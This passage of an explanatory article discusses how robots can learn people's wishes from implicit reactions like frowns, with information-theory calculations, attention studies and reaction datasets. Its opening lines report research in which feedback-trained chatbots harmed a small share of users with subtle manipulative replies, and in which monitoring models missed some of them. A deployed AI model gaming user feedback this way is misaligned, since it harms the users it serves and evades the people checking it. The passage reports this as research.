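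Harm to 2% of users is also easy to miss in an average. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, which contains the cues that trigger the behaviour. Language models could identify many of the openly harmful replies but sometimes missed subtler ones, such as a chatbot asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

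## When does shared context make a reaction informative?

Training can make reactions less reliable, but even a sincere reaction may be of little use. If the person on the sofa frowns at a crossword while the robot takes her tea, her frown has nothing to do with the tea. To recognize this, the robot needs the context they share, such as the scene, the goal, earlier events and the action's outcome.

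### How much a reaction can reveal

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A robot that considers two hypotheses equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and a robot that is sure of one of them has none. The informativeness of a reaction is the amount by which it reduces the robot's uncertainty about the observer's wishes, on average, given what the robot already knows:

informativeness = H(W | C) − H(W | C, X)

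W is what the observer wants, C is the context the robot knows, and X is the observer's reaction. H is the average uncertainty about W that remains once the robot knows the variables after the bar.

In the original tea example, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether she wants the glass left alone. With probability 0.35 it sees a frown, which raises its belief that she does to 0.86 and leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.31, which leaves 0.89 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.79 bits, so her reaction provides about 0.21 bits of information on average.

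Shared context can make a reaction redundant as well as clearer, because a reaction can only remove uncertainty that remains. If the observer said a minute ago that she had finished her tea, the agent can learn little more about the tea from her frown.

What she perceived also limits what her reaction can reveal. If her wishes affect her face only through her evaluation of what she perceived, her frown can't reveal more about them than that evaluation would. Information about her wishes can be lost between the evaluation and the face but not added, a result known as the data-processing inequality. For example, if she couldn't tell whether her tea had been put in the fridge or poured down the sink, her frown couldn't show which she preferred.

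### Four conditions

A frown is evidence about a wish only if people with that wish frown more often, or less often, than people without it. For a frown at the robot taking the glass, this requires four things:

- She attends to the robot.
- She can see what matters, for instance that the glass is still half full.
- She has a stake in the outcome. A visitor may know that the tea belongs to someone else and not care enough to frown.
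- She is reacting to this event and not to her phone.

A person's role affects several of these conditions. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that people may be supervisors, operators, peers or bystanders, and that their role helps determine what they can observe. They also note that feedback can concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about the person's goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help. Even if a robot links a frown to the right event, it may therefore be unable to tell which of these the frown is about.

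If any condition fails, suppose that she frowns with a background probability *b* whatever she wants done with the tea. If *q* is the probability that all four conditions hold, then

P(frown | wish) = q × P(frown | wish, all four hold) + (1 − q) × b

The difference between the two frowning rates falls from 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to 0.5*q*, and *q* can be small even when each condition is likely. If she attends with probability 0.9, can then see what matters with probability 0.8, cares with probability 0.8 and is reacting to this event with probability 0.5, *q* is about 0.29.

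Attention alone can have an effect this large. Suppose she watches the robot 30% of the time and frowns at something else with probability 0.2 when she isn't watching. Someone who wants the glass left alone now frowns with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, and someone who doesn't mind frowns with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.17. From even odds, a frown raises the robot's belief that she wants the glass left alone to 0.32 / 0.49, or about 0.65, instead of the 0.86 it would reach if she were always watching.

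The robot can recover some of this loss by working out when she is watching:

| Her attention | Belief after a frown | Belief after no frown | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always watches | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.21 bits |
| She watches 30% of the time, and the robot can't tell when | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.02 bits |
| She watches 30% of the time, and the robot can tell when | 0.86 if watching, 0.50 if not | 0.31 if watching, 0.50 if not | 0.06 bits |

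Knowing when the observer is watching nearly triples the information the robot gets from her face. It also lets the robot learn from the absence of a frown, which is evidence only if she saw what the robot did.

The robot doesn't need a perfect attention detector. If a detector correctly reports whether the observer is watching 90% of the time, a frown while it reports "watching" raises the robot's belief to 0.81. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to her frowns. If she holds her phone in front of the robot and frowns at a message, the detector may wrongly report "watching" just as she frowns.

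### Learning while someone is watching

A robot can also use attention to decide what to try. A robot putting cups away may already know a safe method and still be looking for a faster one. If it experiments while nobody is there, it may break the cups and get no feedback on what it did. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues therefore changed policy shaping, the method that counts "right" and "wrong" labels, so that the robot explores mainly under supervision. Their algorithm, attention-modified policy shaping, works as follows:

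1. For each situation, the robot keeps one list of actions the teacher has seen and another of actions that have received more approval than disapproval.
2. When the teacher is watching, it chooses at random between two aims, with equal probability. It either tries an action she hasn't seen yet or takes one she has approved, which may lead to situations where more feedback is useful.
3. When nobody is watching, it takes only approved actions.
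4. If no suitable action exists, it follows ordinary policy shaping.

The rule for interpreting feedback stays the same, so any improvement comes from choosing better moments to explore.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to push a cup to the edge of a 48-cell table without pushing it off. Reaching the goal earned 100 points and dropping the cup lost 125, so an agent without human help would tend to avoid the edge where the goal was. A program acted as the teacher and gave feedback on 90% of actions while it was "watching".

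| Teacher watches | Gain in total reward over ordinary policy shaping |
|---|---|
| 20 of 100 attempts | 44% |
| Half the attempts | 26% |
| All attempts | 6% |

The benefit was largest when attention was scarce, as it would be in a home.

The experiment with a real robot was less conclusive. It used data from ten people, who each taught a robot with one of the two algorithms. They watched some attempts and sat behind a curtain during others. Over the 20 attempts in the laboratory, the difference between the algorithms could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.79). The researchers then continued each robot's training in simulation, where the new algorithm again did better on average, but not significantly (p = 0.085).

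In both experiments the robot knew exactly when the teacher was watching. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues planned to replace this knowledge with noisy sensing. A mistaken approval could also do more harm with this algorithm, because the robot would keep repeating the approved action while unsupervised.

People who work alongside a robot are more likely to attend to the task and care how it goes. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the person's own work as implicit feedback. In their main example, a robot passes ingredients to someone who assembles a pizza, and she can also press buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot does. The method assumes that the same weights *w* describe her preferences about both partners' actions:

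preference reward = w · φ_robot + w · φ_human

Here φ lists the relevant features of an action. When she chooses one action over the others available, the robot treats the choice as evidence about *w*, much as in Jeon and colleagues' approach. Combining her actions with her button presses improved the robot's estimates in simulation, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. The method depends heavily on shared context. For example, if she picks up the cheese before the tomatoes, the robot can infer a preference only if it knows both were within reach.

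### Does a frown have a meaning of its own?

Researchers disagree about whether a decoder should use information about the situation as well as the face. Those who favour including the situation argue that expressions don't have fixed meanings. *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites psychological research disputing the idea that particular facial expressions communicate emotions universally, including a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. It also notes that people have smiled at robots' mistakes. *ReactioNet* (2023), a collection of videos that pairs people's reactions with what they were watching, gives the example of a man smiling at a cartoon panda as it swallows food, a smile that would be ambiguous without the cartoon.

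Facial expressions can be misleading. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, one participant frowned for a few seconds, sighed, closed their eyes, glanced away and frowned again while a robot demonstrated a dance it had learned. When the robot asked whether it had performed the dance correctly, the participant said yes.

Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, collected reactions to robots in a game and a photography task, and found that earlier events in the interaction could also influence how people reacted. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly found that people judge the same step by a virtual dog differently depending on how the dog behaved before. Candon and Vázquez (2022), in *Context2*, argue that a robot's model of a person should include facts about both the person and the situation.

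These findings are evidence against giving each expression a fixed meaning, but they don't show that a face is uninformative by itself. A frown can still be informative if it is more common after bad events than after good ones, as it was in the EMPATHIC experiment.

Cui and colleagues gave their decoder only the observer's face so that designers could reuse it. They accept that an expression's meaning may vary with the context, and they expect decoders trained for a particular user or task to work even better. So they disagree with the other side partly about whether a decoder has to work in new settings.

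Every method needs context at some point. Suppose the robot takes the glass half the time and leaves it half the time, at random. A person who wants it left alone frowns with probability 0.6 when the robot takes it and 0.1 when the robot leaves it. For a person who wants it cleared away, the figures are reversed. Both people frown 35% of the time overall, so someone who doesn't know what the robot did can learn nothing about their wishes from a frown. The robot's action alone is also uninformative, because it was random. But if the robot initially considers both wishes equally likely, a frown after it takes the glass raises its belief that the person wants the glass left alone to 0.86. EMPATHIC uses this context after decoding, when the agent connects the decoded evaluation with the event. The dispute is only about whether the decoder needs context earlier, to tell an amused smile from a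 satisfied one.

Another reason to withhold the situation during training is that the network could otherwise ignore the face. In the taxi game, the event alone determines the reward, so a network given the event could learn to predict −5 whenever the taxi hits a parked car. Its training predictions would be perfect, but it would have learned nothing about faces to apply to another task.

### Is the decoder using the person?

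A rule of information theory separates what the situation reveals from what the reaction adds:

information from both = information from context + information the reaction adds, given the context

An experiment that gives a decoder both the context and the person's reaction measures only their combined contribution. To find how much the reaction adds, researchers also have to train a state-only baseline, which receives the context but nothing from the person.

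Candon, Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiment lacks this comparison. They recorded 194 people through webcams as they played two games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. Each player defended one side of the screen. In one game the partner came over to help while it still had enemies of its own to shoot, and in the other it came only after finishing them. Afterwards, 60% of participants said they preferred the late helper, 26% the early one and 14% neither.

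Four standard classifiers predicted these answers from different combinations of information. The table shows their best F1 scores, averaged over the three possible answers. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Simple guessing strategies scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

| Information | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
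|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers about each game | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Survey and nonverbal signals | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Survey, nonverbal signals and further context | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The further context was data from the game, facts about the participant or both. Adding it gave every classifier its best result. But Candon and colleagues never tested the survey with only game data added, so the nonverbal signals may have contributed nothing once the classifier had data on what happened in the game. The improvement from 0.50 to 0.56 is also uncertain, because each figure is the best of several versions and the researchers tried up to 20 ways of encoding the nonverbal signals, which gave those classifiers more chances of a lucky result. However, they tuned the classifiers' settings on the survey data, which favoured the survey.

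Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the two sources in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*. Sixty people wearing virtual-reality headsets followed a robot through a simulated warehouse. The robot switched between guiding them efficiently, spinning on the spot and going the wrong way. The simulation paused before and after each switch so that participants could rate, on a five-point scale, the robot's competence, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were.

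The researchers compared predictions from facial expressions with predictions from other observations, such as the positions and movements of everyone in the warehouse. Facial expressions alone were useful, but spatial information was critical. This may be partly because the robot's behaviour was so revealing. A program that detects the robot spinning can predict a low competence rating from almost any user. The spatial information also wasn't a pure state-only baseline, because it included the user's own movements, and a user who stops following the robot is reacting to it.

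Whether the information comes from the robot or the person matters a great deal if the robot is supposed to learn what this particular person wants, but not if the designer only wants to predict ratings. A decoder that relies on the robot's behaviour will return the average opinion of the people in its training data, even when the person watching the robot plainly disagrees.

A designer can keep the two sources apart by estimating their contributions separately. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

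odds after the reaction = odds from context × P(reaction | wish, context) / P(reaction | no such wish, context)

If the glass is half full, the robot might start with odds of 4 to 1 that the person wants it left alone. A frown is six times as likely if she wants that, so seeing one raises the odds to 24 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. If the glass is empty and the odds start at 1 to 19, the same frown raises the probability only from 0.05 to 0.24. The designer can inspect the factor by which a reaction multiplies the odds, which is six here. If this factor is close to one for every reaction, the decoder isn't using the person's reactions.

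### Datasets of reactions to robot errors

In the ERR@HRI competitions, held since 2024, teams try to detect robots' errors from people's behaviour. The datasets show how often the four conditions fail and how easily other information can take the place of a reaction.

Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, used recordings of 23 employees talking to a robotic well-being coach over four weeks. Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and separately when the employee seemed confused or uncomfortable. For the 2025 competition, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, used almost 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) replaced conversations with webcam videos of people watching robots and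 humans fail. The organisers provided a baseline program for each task:

| Competition | What the program had to detect | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Robot mistakes | F1 of 0.54 |
| 2024 | User awkwardness | F1 of 0.57 |
| 2025 | Departures from the robot's designed behaviour | Found 40%, with 163 false alarms |
| 2025 | Attempts by the user to interrupt and correct the robot | Found 29%, with 97 false alarms |
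| 2026 | Whether the viewer was watching a failure | F1 of 0.50 |
| 2026 | Whether the viewer expected things to end badly | AUC of 0.56 |

AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In 2024, mistakes took up about 17% of the test recordings. A program that always predicted "no mistake" would have been right about 83% of the time, while the baseline was right 71% of the time. In every competition, some teams beat the baselines, so decoders can do better than these results.

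In the 2025 recordings, the annotators found 414 errors by the robot's own standards and 224 occasions when users tried to correct it. Cao and colleagues note that users did not react to every error. Some may not have noticed or cared. A decoder that relies only on the person's reactions cannot detect an error that produces none.

In both 2024 and 2025, the audio included the robot's voice as well as the user's, so a program could detect an interruption from overlapping voices, or a failure to respond from a long silence, without learning anything about how people react. Neither Spitale and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report a baseline that used only the robot's side of the conversation. Zhao and colleagues did run a similar check on their customer-service agents. When they shifted the customers' reactions by one segment, the agents' improvement disappeared.

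The 2026 competition removed this shortcut by giving the main programs only the viewer's face. In one dataset, 45 people watched 46 videos, 40 of which showed a failure. The baseline mostly answered "failure" and rarely recognised the videos without one. This result doesn't rule out useful information in faces, because the baseline had only 36 people to learn from and the viewers, unlike the people in the taxi experiment, may have had little stake in someone else's failures.

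Adding the context would not help answer the question here, because the correct answer depends entirely on which video was playing. A program that saw the video would not need the viewer's reaction. The other dataset from 2026 is better suited to a state-only baseline. It contains reactions from 29 people to 30 videos that stopped before the outcome, and each label records whether that viewer expected a good or bad outcome. Two people can expect different outcomes from the same video, so the face could add information that the video doesn't contain. Parreira and colleagues also released the videos, so researchers could compare programs that use the video, the face, or both.

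### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A suitable experiment would need people who want different things in the same situation. Suppose each participant sits at a table with six snacks and secretly chooses three to take home. A robot then removes some of the snacks in a random order, and the participant permanently loses any chosen snack it takes. Participants therefore have a stake in what the robot does, but no one can infer their choices from its actions.

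The researchers would vary two of the conditions. In half the rounds, participants would watch the robot. In the other half, they would do a paid puzzle while an eye tracker recorded when they looked up. In half of each kind of round, the robot would show where it put the snack. In the rest, it would take the snack behind a screen and either save it for the participant or throw it away, without revealing which.

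Four decoders would then estimate whether each participant wanted what the robot had just done:

- one that receives only the context, including the snack, the robot's action and the earlier rounds
- one that receives only the face
- one that receives both
- one that receives both during training, but in the test gets the face of another participant who saw the same event and had made the opposite choice

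Scores in bits on new participants would measure how much each source contributed. The researchers would repeat the test with a new task, such as packing a suitcase, to find out which decoders transfer.

| Possible result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Context and face together do no better than context alone, and swapping faces changes nothing | The decoder ignores the person |
| Both together do best with snacks, but the face alone does best with clothes | Context helps in a familiar task and hinders transfer |
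| Both together do best in both tasks | Designers should include the context |
| The face helps only when participants watch and can see the outcome | Attention and visibility matter as the theory predicts |

The rounds behind the screen would also check the experiment. If participants can't know whether the robot saved the snack, their faces can't reveal it. A decoder that can still distinguish the outcomes must be using some other clue, such as the sound of the bin.

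The experiment would need many more rounds to measure the effect in distracted participants than in attentive ones. If people behaved as in the tea example, a reaction would carry 0.21 bits of information if the person always watched, but 0.02 bits if they watched 30% of the time and the decoder couldn't tell when. A study large enough to find the effect in attentive participants could easily miss it in distracted ones, who are more like the person reading on the sofa.
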